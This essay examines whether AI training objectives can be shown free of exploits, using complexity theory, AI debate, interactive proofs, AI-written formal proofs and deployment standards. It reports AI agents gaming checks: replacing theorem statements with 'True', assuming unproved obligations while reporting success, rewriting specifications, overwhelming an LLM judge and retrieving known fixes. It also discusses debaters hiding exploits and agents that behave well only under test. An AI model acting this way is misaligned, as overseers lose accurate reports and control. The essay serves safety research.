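In the worst case, judging a single strategy is extremely hard. Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk (2013) prove this in *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* for strategies that may repeat their steps. They treat each possible state of a computer with limited memory as a situation in the environment, where the only action is to let the computer take its next step. The strategy is just "keep taking that action", but predicting whether it ever reaches a particular outcome requires predicting the computer's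 answer.

If that outcome is harmful, deciding whether the strategy does harm is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A computer with 50 bits of memory can pass through 2⁵⁰ states before it answers, which takes about 36 million years at one state per second.

An office floor that takes 36 million years to rot is not a practical concern, so we can count only harm that occurs within a feasible number of steps. If chance also plays no part, simulating the strategy takes a feasible number of steps too. Checking an exploit is then quick in theory, but a company may have no good simulator and be unable to wait a year to see whether the harm occurs.

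Even short runs can be hard to judge if the inspector sees only the first half of a plan. A commenter under Wentworth's earlier post compared this case to PSPACE. Inspectors face it whenever they judge one action, such as a request for more computer access, without knowing what the system would do next.

### Outcomes that depend on chance

The planning results showed that chance can make even a short list of actions hard to judge exactly. Goldsmith and colleagues prove this with an environment that assigns random values to the variables of a logical formula and reaches a particular outcome only if those values make the formula true. The outcome is more likely than not exactly when more than half of the possible assignments satisfy the formula, and deciding whether they do is the standard PP-complete problem.

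Repeated simulation usually gets around this, but it works less well for harms that are rare and severe. Suppose a robot does 8 points of good a day by cleaning, but on one day in 10,000 it overheats and starts a fire that does 100,000 points of harm. Its average real value is then 8 − 10 = −2 points a day.

An inspector who simulates 10,000 days has a 37% chance of seeing no fire and concluding that the robot is excellent. Seeing one fire wouldn't settle the matter either, because the robot would be worth having if it started fewer than 80 fires per million days. It starts about 100 on average, but the count in a million-day simulation typically differs from that by about 10. Even simulating a million days, or more than 2,700 years, therefore gives only moderately strong evidence that the strategy is an exploit.

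### Disagreement about the intended goal

More computation doesn't help when people disagree about what counts as harm. Rajan examined 873 patches from a programming model's training data that passed their tests but didn't match the text of the reference solution. How many of them were wrong depends heavily on how "wrong" is defined.

| What counts as wrong | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the reference on any tested input | 530 | 60.7% |
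| Differs on an input that the task describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Differs on such an input, and at least one of two AI reviewers calls it wrong | 92 | 10.5% |
| Differs on such an input, and both reviewers call it wrong | 56 | 6.4% |

In 15 of the cases that the first reviewer considered harmless, the patch followed the task description more closely than the reference solution did. Running the code showed that the two solutions behaved differently, but not which one the designers should have wanted. No person labelled these patches, so the table shows disagreement between models, and people might agree more or less often.

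Specialists may also have to judge whether a result is an exploit. One scientific grader in Rajan's audit accepted a reconstructed map with its values multiplied by 1.34. Whether this is an exploit depends on how much error is acceptable for the method, and Rajan left that decision to experts in the field.

Wentworth and Christiano had such a dispute about portable air conditioners. A single-hose model blows indoor air outside, which draws warm air into the room. Its official efficiency rating is 20–30% lower than a two-hose model's. But according to *Preregistration*, a post about a planned test, 80% of the rating's weight falls on conditions where outdoor air is only 3°F (1.6°C) warmer than indoor air. The post cites an estimate that the same ratings imply an efficiency of roughly zero when the difference is 15°F (8.3°C).

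If the rating is the objective, the single-hose design is a possible exploit. A test can measure how well the machine cools a room at each temperature, but it can't determine how much weight the rating should give to hot days. Someone who wants relief in a heatwave and someone who wants a slightly cooler bedroom can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the design exploits the rating.

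### When the asymmetry disappears

Complexity theory applies only to definite questions, so it doesn't cover disagreement about goals. It does cover cases where the goal is clear but judging one strategy is hard. Goldsmith and colleagues found that if judging a strategy is complete for some class, deciding whether a successful strategy exists is typically complete for NP with access to a solver for that class. The table applies this result to exploits with short descriptions.

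| Judging one strategy | "There is an exploit" | "There is no exploit" |
|---|---|---|
| P | NP | coNP |
| PP | NPᴾᴾ | coNPᴾᴾ |
| PSPACE | PSPACE | PSPACE |

In the first row, an exploit is a witness that anyone can check quickly. In the second, the attacker can still write the exploit down, but checking it exactly may be infeasible. In the third, proving that an objective has an exploit and proving that it has none belong to the same complexity class, so the asymmetry between them disappears.

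This is because a computer can reuse memory. It can write down one short strategy, check whether it is an exploit, then erase its work and move on to the next. Trying them all may take exponential time, but never needs much more memory than checking one. If none is an exploit, the computer certifies the objective. Certifying is also at least as hard as checking one strategy, because an environment may allow only one.

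The asymmetry also disappeared for strategies too long to write down, but limiting their length restored it when runs were short. A length limit doesn't restore it here because even a one-line strategy can be hard to judge.

Certifying an objective is no easier than before, because PSPACE contains coNP, and most theorists believe that it is larger. But refuting an objective is now as hard in principle as certifying it. An auditor who finds a harmful strategy may be unable to prove that it is harmful, and a company that wants to deploy the system can dispute the report.

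When harm is hard to judge, inspection suffers much more than training does, because a system that maximizes a score needs only the score, which may still be easy to compute. The system can find and use an exploit without anyone, including the system itself, being able to tell that the strategy does harm.

A method that let people settle every PSPACE question with outside help would work whether the answer was yes or no, so it could show that an objective has no exploit as well as show that it has one. Researchers hope that debates between AI systems can provide some of that help.

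Designers can also bring back the asymmetry by choosing a kind of harm that is easier to check. For example, they can forbid the robot to pour water behind the skirting board, instead of asking whether the floor will rot. One recording of the robot pouring water there is then enough to refute the claim that every high-scoring strategy obeys the rule. However, the rule also forbids pouring a harmless amount and doesn't cover other ways of ruining the floor.

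## Can AI provers or debaters supply the missing proof?

Christiano's plan, in which AI systems search for flaws and people confirm them, is well suited to finding exploits. But someone who has to approve an objective needs a reason to believe that no exploit is left, and even a long list of confirmed exploits doesn't provide that reason.

### Finding and fixing

Under this plan, an AI system reports an exploit, people confirm it and repair the grader, and the system searches again. The loop stops when the system finds no exploit. The final evidence is therefore always a failed search, and its strength depends on how well the system can find exploits.

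*FM-Agent* (2026) illustrates how many bugs can remain after a search. It describes a system in which language models work out what each part of a large program should do and then check the code against that specification. The system found 522 new bugs, 339 of them in one compiler. A method that skipped the check against a specification found only 57 in the same compiler, so fixing all 57 would still have left hundreds. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) raises the general question of how many bugs, if any, remain in a program after AI has found many.

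Repairs can also conflict with each other. A commenter under Wentworth's post compared this to a medical test, which can avoid false positives by declaring everyone healthy or false negatives by declaring everyone ill, but can avoid both only with great difficulty. Likewise, a camera program that deducts points for every bump in the rug will penalize a robot for a cable that somebody laid there.

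The loop can end in a certificate if the search also proves that it missed nothing, as the best-reply calculation does for poker. Few objectives allow such a search, so researchers have looked for other ways to get a trustworthy verdict of "no exploit" from AI systems that nobody fully trusts.

### One side has to name an exploit

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Each system answers a question, then they take turns making short statements, and the judge decides who wins. In one example the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge has to follow only this one line of argument, although the full reason for the answer includes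 every argument either side could have made.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A debate about an objective can be very short. Alice says that no exploit exists, and Bob has to name one. The judge checks whether Bob's strategy scores well and does harm. If an exploit exists, a perfect Bob will find it and win, so if he can't name one, none exists. With a perfect Bob, the judge can settle a claim covering 2³⁰⁰ strategies by checking at most one of them.

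A second move covers the harder task of designing a safe objective. Alice proposes an objective and Bob tries to name an exploit in it. If both play perfectly and a safe objective exists, Alice wins by proposing one. This game has the form of a Σ₂P problem, "there is an objective such that, for every strategy, …", where Alice chooses the objective and Bob chooses the strategy.

Longer debates help when the harm itself is hard to recognize. Suppose a one-line strategy runs for 2⁵⁰ steps and the two sides disagree about where it ends up. Alice states the situation at the end and at the halfway point, and Bob says which half contains a mistake. Alice then states the situation in the middle of that half, and so on. After 50 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. (This version works only if chance plays no part.)

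Irving and colleagues proved that debate with optimal play can answer every question in PSPACE with a polynomial-time judge, if the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question. To prove this, they write the question as "there is an *x*₁ such that for every *x*₂ there is an *x*₃ …", ending in a condition that can be checked quickly. Alice picks the values that follow "there is" and Bob picks the values that follow "for every", so Alice can force a win exactly when the statement is true. PSPACE contains coNP, so the theorem covers the claim that an objective has no exploit.

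The debate theorem assumes optimal play. A judge who can't assume it has to check the result alone and can then settle only questions in NP. The judge can confirm an exploit that Bob names without trusting either side, but if Bob names none, the judge has only another failed search, which doesn't prove that no exploit exists. Irving and colleagues call their theorem an analogy and don't expect practical learning algorithms to reach all of PSPACE.

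Debate gives Bob a stronger incentive to report exploits than an ordinary audit does, because training rewards Bob for each exploit that convinces the judge. But the theorem assumes that both sides try to win every debate. If Alice and Bob are copies of one model, and that model does better in the long run when people approve a faulty objective, Bob may find the exploit and not report it.

The 2018 experiment was much simpler. Two systems argued about which digit an image showed, and the judge was a weak classifier that saw only the pixels they revealed. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Competition can help a weak judge, at least in a game where the debaters choose which pixels to show but can't lie about them.

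### A flaw that nobody can locate

Debate can fail even if both sides want to win. Suppose Alice claims that 8,633, the product of 89 and 97, is prime. This is a universal claim, since it means that no smaller number except 1 divides 8,633. Bob can quickly tell that it is false, because dividing 2⁸⁶³² by 8,633 leaves a remainder of 7,020, and for a prime the remainder would be 1. But this test doesn't reveal a factor.

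Alice now splits the possible factors into ten intervals and claims that each one contains no factor. Bob has to say which claim is false. That is easy for such a small number, but nobody knows a feasible way to do it for one with several hundred digits, so Bob loses the debate even though he is right and knows it. (The judge could run the test too in this example, but it stands for debates in which the judge can't check Bob's reasons for doubt.) A debater could hide the flaw in an argument that an objective has no exploit in the same way, by dividing the strategies into groups and claiming that each group is safe.

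*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and notes that it arose on its own in earlier experiments. The method in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids this problem by letting an honest debater win with limited computation, but the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that people could judge. For a large program, that would mean explaining how and why every piece of the code works.

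In the 2025 protocol, Alice, the prover, still splits the claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, now only states how likely each part is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She earns points in proportion to Bob's error if she is right and loses points otherwise. The debate continues with that part until a person judges the last one.

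In the example with ten intervals, Bob can be certain that the whole claim is false because exactly one of its ten parts is false, and still rate each part 90% likely to be true. Alice can't locate the factor either, so she will usually pick a true part, where Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that part in the same way, the error shrinks to about 1 point, so she gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

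Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always do this with computation not too much greater than Alice's, as long as Alice splits each claim into only a few parts. With *q* parts, the bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³𐞥, which for ten parts is about a billion. (An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of the way it defined one of its conditions. A revision in July 2026 corrected it.)

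That condition concerns an honest Alice. Bob can also attack a true argument by expressing doubt about many of its parts, so Alice needs an argument that survives small doubts, which the paper calls stable. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a majority still supports the drug after a few studies turn out to be flawed. If Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects even a true claim. This is by design, because the protocol can't tell true and false arguments apart when neither is stable.

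Claims about every strategy tend to be unstable. The claim "None of these ten groups contains an exploit" is false if even one group contains an exploit, so a 1% doubt about each group can add up to a 10% doubt about the claim. If Alice repeatedly halves a set of 2³⁰⁰ strategies until single strategies remain, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice a reward of only 1 in 2³⁰¹, which is too small to distinguish from zero with any feasible amount of training.

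The theorem also covers only questions whose answer, yes or no, has a proof of manageable length. People must be able to check that proof in principle, using their own judgment in place of formal rules where necessary. The protocol can save a judge from having to read the proof, but the theorem gives no guarantee when an objective is safe and there is no short proof of its safety.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can follow the rules, tell the truth, and still use the transcript to disclose information it should have kept private.

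### Random questions instead of an opponent

An interactive proof needs only one prover, which may be completely dishonest, and an inspector who asks it random questions. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan introduced the best-known example, the sum-check protocol, in 1990.

The first step is to turn "no exploit" into a sum. Suppose the office robot makes two yes-or-no choices. It hides the mess if *x* = 1, and it leaves the lights on if *y* = 1. Hiding the mess does harm, and the camera now gives a good score only if the robot doesn't hide it. An exploit would need both *x* and 1 − *x* to equal 1, so we can write

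*g*(*x*, *y*) = *x*(1 − *x*)(1 + *y*)

This expression is positive for an exploit and 0 for every other strategy, so the objective has no exploit exactly when *g* adds up to 0 over the four strategies. The factor 1 + *y* double-counts exploits with the lights on, but this doesn't affect whether the total is 0.

The protocol lets an inspector confirm the total without adding it up. All its arithmetic is modulo 97, meaning we keep only the remainder after dividing by 97, so −60 becomes 37. The modulus has to be a prime larger than any total that could occur.

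| Round | Prover's message | Inspector's check | Random challenge | Value to match next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3*x*(1 − *x*) | At 0 and 1 it gives 0 + 0 = 0, the claimed total | *x* = 5 | 3 × 5 × (−4) = −60, or 37 |
| 2 | −20(1 + *y*) | At 0 and 1 it gives −20 − 40 = −60, or 37 | *y* = 7 | −20 × 8 = −160, or 34 |

The first message is the sum of *g* over both values of *y*, with *x* left open. The second is *g* with *x* set to 5. At the end, the inspector calculates *g*(5, 7) = 5 × (−4) × 8 = −160, which is also 34, and accepts. This is the only time the inspector evaluates *g*, and the point (5, 7) doesn't correspond to a strategy.

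To see why a false claim fails, suppose a camera gives a good score whether or not the robot hides the mess. The expression is then *x*(1 + *y*), and its true total is 3. A prover that claims a total of 0 can't send the correct first message, 3*x*, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3, not the claimed 0. It could send 63 + 68*x* instead, whose values add up to 194, which is 0 modulo 97. But two different straight lines agree at one point at most, and these two agree only at *x* = 5. After any other challenge, the prover must defend a false value in the second round, where it again has at most one chance in 97 of succeeding. Overall, it succeeds at most about 2% of the time, and a larger prime makes the chance negligible.

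The inspector's challenges have to be unpredictable, because a prover that knew the first one would be 5 could send a false message that passes that challenge and tell the truth from then on. A record of the conversation therefore convinces only people who trust that the inspector chose the challenges at random, whereas anyone can recheck a certificate.

With 300 choices, the inspector would read 300 short messages and evaluate *g* once. For its first message alone, the prover would have to sum *g* over all settings of the other 299 choices, and repeat this for a few values of the first choice. Each sum has 2²⁹⁹ terms to add, unless *g* has structure that allows a shortcut. In general, the prover has to count the exploits, which theorists believe is harder than finding one.

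Adi Shamir proved, also in 1990, that interactive proofs can settle every question in PSPACE, which is also the limit of debate with optimal play. The guarantee holds whatever the prover's goals. The protocol still needs formulas for both the score and the harm, and no known prover is fast enough for a large objective. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention several recent attempts to have machine-learning models give proofs of this kind that their outputs are correct.

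### Proofs that AI systems write

In an ordinary formal proof, the prover writes the proof in the language of a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The check needs no opponent or random questions, and its result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it.

AI systems have become very good at writing such proofs. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about infinitely many zeros. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for any person to digest. A day later, the organization that develops Lean had run the checker and expressed "full confidence" in the proof.

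AI agents also write proofs about software, where the universal claim is that a program behaves correctly on every input. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) moved CompCert from Rocq to Lean. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the C program should. The first version of that proof took about three person-years. One expert directing many agents rebuilt the current version in about six weeks, including all 4,908 of its proof obligations (the separate claims to be proved). Only three of the expert's 1,071 interactions with the agents gave technical direction.

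In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used agents to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching. Its kernel, the core that controls the hardware, has 6,657 lines of code. The proof development has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 per kernel line, and took 102 days. One theorem is that if a user types "echo hello world", the machine can print only "hello world" or one of a list of permitted error messages. This holds for every order in which eight processor cores might take their steps, and for power cuts at any moment. The proof exposed 13 bugs, including ten in the kernel and two in the model of the hardware and its translation.

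Proofs about software now take much less human labour. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write and verify a collection of security software, and an automatic prover confirmed 49,280 proof obligations. One encryption scheme took about six hours of supervision, compared with six weeks for a junior developer doing similar work by hand. In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) reports that agents proved more than 1,200 theorems about three existing programs with almost no human labour and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot.

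Larger programs are still difficult. Logical Intelligence (2026) announced a score of 100% on Verina, a benchmark of single functions. But *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) required agents to write and verify whole collections of code with many interdependent parts. The best agent fully solved 27 of the 43 collections and proved none of the required statements for the hardest ones.

Even the best AI prover can find a short proof that an objective has no exploit only if such a proof exists, so designers will have to choose objectives for which proofs are manageable.

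### Proving the wrong theorem

A kernel confirms that a proof establishes its statement, but the statement itself can be wrong or misread. When Wang and colleagues first audited the translation of CompCert, they found that agents had replaced 1,091 theorem statements with "True", which is trivial to prove. The code still compiled, but they caught the problem before the main proof work began because they had assigned reviewers to compare every statement with the original.

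In a subtler case, one xv6 theorem was supposed to show that files survive a crash, but it assumed that the machine restarts each time with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it didn't cover the files on the disk at the time of the crash. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document that Kaashoek and Zeldovich hadn't read in full. They learned of it only when they asked whether all the work was finished.

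A true and relevant theorem can also leave out something important. One main theorem about lean-zip, a file-compression program that AI agents wrote and verified, is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. This theorem alone doesn't rule out a program that leaves the data unchanged. In Philipp's collection, an agent put two inputs in the wrong order when it derived keys for SSH, a protocol for secure connections. Every obligation passed because none covered the order. The mistake surfaced when the first encrypted message failed to reach another program correctly.

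Agents may weaken a statement to make it easier to prove. Philipp's agent could not prove some obligations about an encryption scheme, so it told the prover to assume them and reported success. When a rule prohibited this, it began excluding pieces of code from the proof. Agents working on xv6 sometimes rewrote what a function was supposed to do until the proof went through. In these cases, the checker's acceptance had become the objective, and the agents had found exploits in it.

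One remedy is to set the theorem before the agent starts. In *LARK* (2026), which verifies AI-written programs for graphics processors, the task determines the theorem before anyone sees the program. An agent's mistake can then make a proof fail, but can't produce a certificate for the wrong theorem. Ye and colleagues let agents challenge a specification by proving that no program could meet it. These proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed.

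Even the right theorem assumes that everything underneath the program works. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how an AI agent ran lean-zip on 105 million test inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses, and it could crash lean-zip through a part that nobody had verified. This fits the finding of *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, that verified systems have failed mostly at their unverified interfaces.

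The checking software can have faults too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a very short, invalid proof that Lean appeared to accept. Lean's logic and its compiled code gave different answers for one operation on text, and anything can be proved from that contradiction. The kernel was sound, and a list of the proof's assumptions showed that the proof relied on the compiler. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within days.

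### From the specification to the intended goal

Careful people can find and repair most of these faults, but the gap between a specification and what its writers want is harder to close. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, wrote formal specifications for 500 real software problems and tested how much they helped a model, Claude Opus 4.8. About a quarter of the model's solutions that passed every test were wrong on some input. The model solved 95.1% of the problems when given a correct specification to prove its code against, up from 85.0%. When it had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit, and most of the others covered only part of the required behaviour.

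To prove that an objective has no exploit, a prover needs formal definitions of both the score and the harm. The score is usually a program already, but the harm depends on the intended goal, which the designers couldn't write down. Any definition of harm they write is another proxy, which can have its own exploits. Suppose they prove that no robot can score well while leaving dirt on the floor, under the rug or behind the cupboard. The theorem doesn't rule out a robot that scores well by tipping the dirt into the neighbours' office.

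It can be worth proving that a system meets even a partial definition. The theorem about xv6 allows only permitted output, which completely rules out a large class of failures, as no amount of testing could. But it doesn't require any output, so a machine that printed nothing would satisfy it, and it doesn't rule out one program reading another's data. Writing the definition can also reveal problems. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich specified the command that stops a running program, they noticed that giving it the number 0 would stop some future program as soon as it started, which was plainly not what anyone wanted, even though it broke none of the kernel's internal rules.

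Companies that now hope to verify the world's software face the same limit. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that someone first has to specify how a program should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything that happens once people use it. Debate has an advantage here, because its judge is a person and Bob can object to a strategy that no written rule forbids.

Ma and colleagues state that nothing can guarantee that a formal specification matches an intention expressed only in ordinary language. Instead, they have AI auditors try to build a faulty program that meets the specification. One such program is enough to show that the specification is too weak. If the auditors find none, the claim that every program meeting the specification does what people want rests on a failed search.

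## What standard should an objective meet before deployment?

Most audits neither find an exploit nor prove that none exists, but the decision whether to deploy the system still has to be made. People disagree about what to require before deployment, mainly because they disagree about how to treat the strategies nobody has examined.

### What a verdict covers

A confirmed exploit proves that one version of an objective is exploitable. When the designers patch the grader, they create a new version, and the old exploit may provide no evidence about whether that version is exploitable.

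*Gaia2* (2026) reports an exploit that arose when its developers trained an agent using the grader from their benchmark for AI agents. The agent learned to fill its actions with strings of increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language model judging them and earned undeserved passes. The developers added a check on style, and the trick stopped working in later experiments. The exploit was enough to show that the first version of the grader was flawed, but failing to find one in the later experiments doesn't prove that the second version has none.

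A certificate for one version generally doesn't carry over to the next, but it does if the patch only takes points away and the pass mark stays the same. In that case, every exploit in the new version was already an exploit in the old one. But suppose the office's patched camera also deducts points for cables under the rug, and the manager lowers the pass mark from 8 to 6.5 to be fair to honest robots. Some strategies that score 6.5 with the patched camera do harm, so the certificate for a mark of 8 doesn't apply.

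A clearance based on a failed search for exploits can also lapse even if the grader hasn't changed, because a stronger model is better at finding exploits and a new tool adds strategies. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of graders for robots, points out that developers measure how well a grader agrees with the truth before any system has searched it for weaknesses. That measurement no longer holds once a system trains on the grader. The survey recommends scoring the trained system twice, once with the grader it trained on and once with a panel of graders not used in its training.

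### What a mistake costs

Suppose deploying a system is worth 1 if its objective has no exploit and −*L* if it has one, and holding the system back is worth 0. Deploying is then better on average than holding back only if the probability of an exploit is below 1/(1 + *L*).

The table shows how many failed searches it takes to get below that limit, starting from even odds that an exploit exists, if each search independently has a 90% chance of finding it. In the last column, as in the earlier example, every attacker misses the same fifth of exploits, and the 90% chance applies to the rest.

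| Loss from an exploit (*L*) | Highest acceptable chance of an exploit | Failed searches needed | Needed if attackers share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 1 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.2% | 3 | No number is enough |
| 50,000 | 0.002% | 5 | No number is enough |

This model is crude because it assumes that the system will use any exploit that exists. But it explains why people who agree about the evidence can disagree about deployment. One decent audit may be enough for an office robot. If an exploit could cause a loss 50,000 times the system's value, more searching by the same kinds of attacker won't justify deployment. The designers then need a different kind of evidence or a way to reduce *L*. Otherwise, they have to refuse to deploy the system.

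### Demanding a proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of AI systems above some level of risk or capability should have to show that their systems are safe, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. The proposed guarantee has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that model. The proof may put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. For the cleaning robot, it might show that the chance of mess staying under the rug overnight is at most one in a thousand.

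Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't guarantee that an AI system is safe. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months before its release, but users got around its precautions within a day. The researchers also cite the history of bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

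Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a popular tool for testing software, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that under the proposal someone would still have to show that the world model matches the world. One related proposal would require DNA synthesis machines to prove that what they make is safe for humans, which would require far more knowledge of biology than anyone has. Hatfield-Dodds also says that even a network with a few billion parameters is much too large for verification tools. Andrew Dickson makes a similar point about physical systems in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers had no guarantee that the Perseverance Mars lander would land successfully, even though they had one that its software would run as designed.

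*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the proposal by arguing that a model can be correct without being exact. For example, it can predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. The verifier can also check a system's outputs before they take effect, so nobody has to prove anything about the whole network. In one design, a capable controller may act freely as long as a simple backup controller could still bring the system back to safety, and the verifier needs to look only a few steps ahead. A monitor compares events with the model's predictions and switches to the backup if they diverge.

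This is a good answer to the objection about network size. It works less well for the world model, because "nothing will happen that the model excludes" is another universal claim. The monitor can catch an event that refutes this claim, but that helps only if the event comes before the harm.

Requiring proof would also keep nearly every learned reward model out of use, whether or not it had an exploit. That may be reasonable when *L* is 50,000, but it would be silly for most office robots.

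### Refusing permission

If neither proof nor testing can establish that an objective has no exploit, a regulator can refuse permission. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, propose this for AI agents that plan over long periods. They argue that such agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this in sufficiently capable agents. They would forbid developers to build these agents and strictly control the resources needed to do so.

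The calculation for failed searches supports them if their premise is right. If a system recognizes a test and behaves well until it ends, the probability *d* that the test reveals a problem is close to zero, so passing barely changes the odds. A ban that starts at deployment may also come too late, because a dangerous system could do harm during the test. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Cohen is a research fellow, refers to "AI systems that cannot be safely tested".

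Someone also has to decide which agents are "sufficiently capable". The same asymmetry applies to that decision, because a demonstration can prove that a system has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one. Controls on resources partly avoid this problem, since inspectors can count chips without testing what a system can do with them.

In the US, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, opposes stopping or pausing development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes his 30 November 2026 outline for legislation, in which he calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He also believes it is possible to build AI safely.

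Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the worry about other countries doesn't depend on who raises it. The belief that safe AI is possible is a weaker objection, because Cohen and colleagues are concerned with whether people can tell that a particular system has a safe design. People may be unable to tell even if such a design exists.

### A reason why there is nothing to find

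Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks designers should have a short argument for why a system is secure, instead of a long list of attacks they have blocked. MIRI's fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) describes a computer that has to protect a file of passwords. If its owners encrypt the file, they have to hide the key. Hiding seven keys in seven places is hardly better than hiding two, because an attacker who finds the first two has probably found a way to read the whole disk. It is better to store each password only in a scrambled form that is infeasible to reverse. The computer scrambles whatever a user types and compares the result with the stored version, so its security no longer depends on keeping the file hidden.

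When an objective is patched to block one exploit, the system tends to move to the most similar strategy that the patch doesn't cover. Yudkowsky calls this the "nearest unblocked strategy." For example, if a cleaning robot is penalized when a camera detects a bulge in the rug, it can spread the dirt under the rug thinly enough to leave no bulge.

The dialogue also says that nobody should build an AI system that runs a search which would hurt people if it found anything. Training on an objective is a search for high-scoring strategies, so by this rule an auditor's failure to find an exploit isn't enough. The designers need a reason to think there is no exploit for training to find.

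According to *Security mindset*, a later post on the same idea, a good security argument reaches a conclusion that matters from as few assumptions as possible, all of them very certain. Each added assumption makes the argument less likely to hold. If each has an independent 95% chance of being true, two are both true about 90% of the time, but ten are all true only about 60% of the time. A shield that prevents the robot from lifting the rug does well by this standard, at least for harms that involve the rug.

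The dialogue's sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, says that blocking imagined attacks isn't enough for something new and complicated that has to withstand optimization. A commenter on the sequel doubted that everyone needs such a high standard. Large companies lose money to fraud every year and skip the elaborate precautions experts would like, because the losses are a tiny fraction of their costs. They would go out of business if fraud rose a hundredfold, but they consider that unlikely.

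This policy is sensible when losses are small and visible, as long as the fraudsters don't suddenly become much better. A company that trains each new model on an old grader can't assume that its models won't improve that quickly.

A more practical problem with demanding a short argument is that nobody has one for most learned graders. A company under pressure to deploy may also accept a plausible argument with a hidden flaw, which would be worse than admitting that it had only searched for exploits and found none.

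### Saying exactly what the search covered

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can be based on tests if it includes their coverage and assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that travels a million miles without human intervention. They write that its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles, as long as conditions stay the same. (This is only probable because a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of passing the test.) The estimate may no longer hold if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to such cars.

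The statement "we found no exploits in this objective" omits most of the details a reader needs to judge the search. The clearance below is invented, but it includes them.

| What the clearance states | Example for the office robot |
|---|---|
| Version and pass mark | Camera program 2.3, average score of at least 7 a day |
| What counts as harm | Average real value below 0, as the office manager judges it |
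| Strategies covered | Anything this robot can do on one floor in 30 days |
| Attacker | A named AI model that can read the camera's code |
| Search budget | 10,000 attempts, with feedback after each |
| Performance on known exploits | Found 17 of 20 that another team had planted |
| Result | Two exploits found and repaired, then none in a full new search |
| Check with other graders | Three graders not used in training agreed on 97 of 100 sampled days |
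| When it lapses | Any change to the camera, the robot's model or its tools |

An honest clearance is therefore limited to the claim that a particular attacker, with a given level of access and budget, found no exploit among a given set of strategies. The designers can consider that result together with the harm a mistake would cause, but they still have to guess how well the planted exploits represent the ones nobody thought of. If *L* is 500 and attackers may share a blind spot, even a perfectly written clearance isn't enough to justify deployment.

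A company that chooses its own auditor can influence the result by picking the one least likely to find an exploit. Anthropic's 2026 framework for legislation would counter such "evaluator shopping" with a system for rating and assigning evaluators, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

### Revising the grader as the system improves

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, argues that no fixed reward stays effective as a system becomes more capable, so developers have to keep rebuilding the grader alongside the system. It says a grader should be easy to run at scale, faithful to what people want and hard to exploit, but that most existing graders have only two of these qualities. Software tests, for example, are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover only a small part of what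 users want.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model to repair software. The tests checked only the finished repair, so the model could pass by looking up the original fix. In an earlier analysis, only 4.32% of attempts retrieved a ready-made solution, but those attempts passed 72.34% of the time, compared with 59.99% for all attempts.

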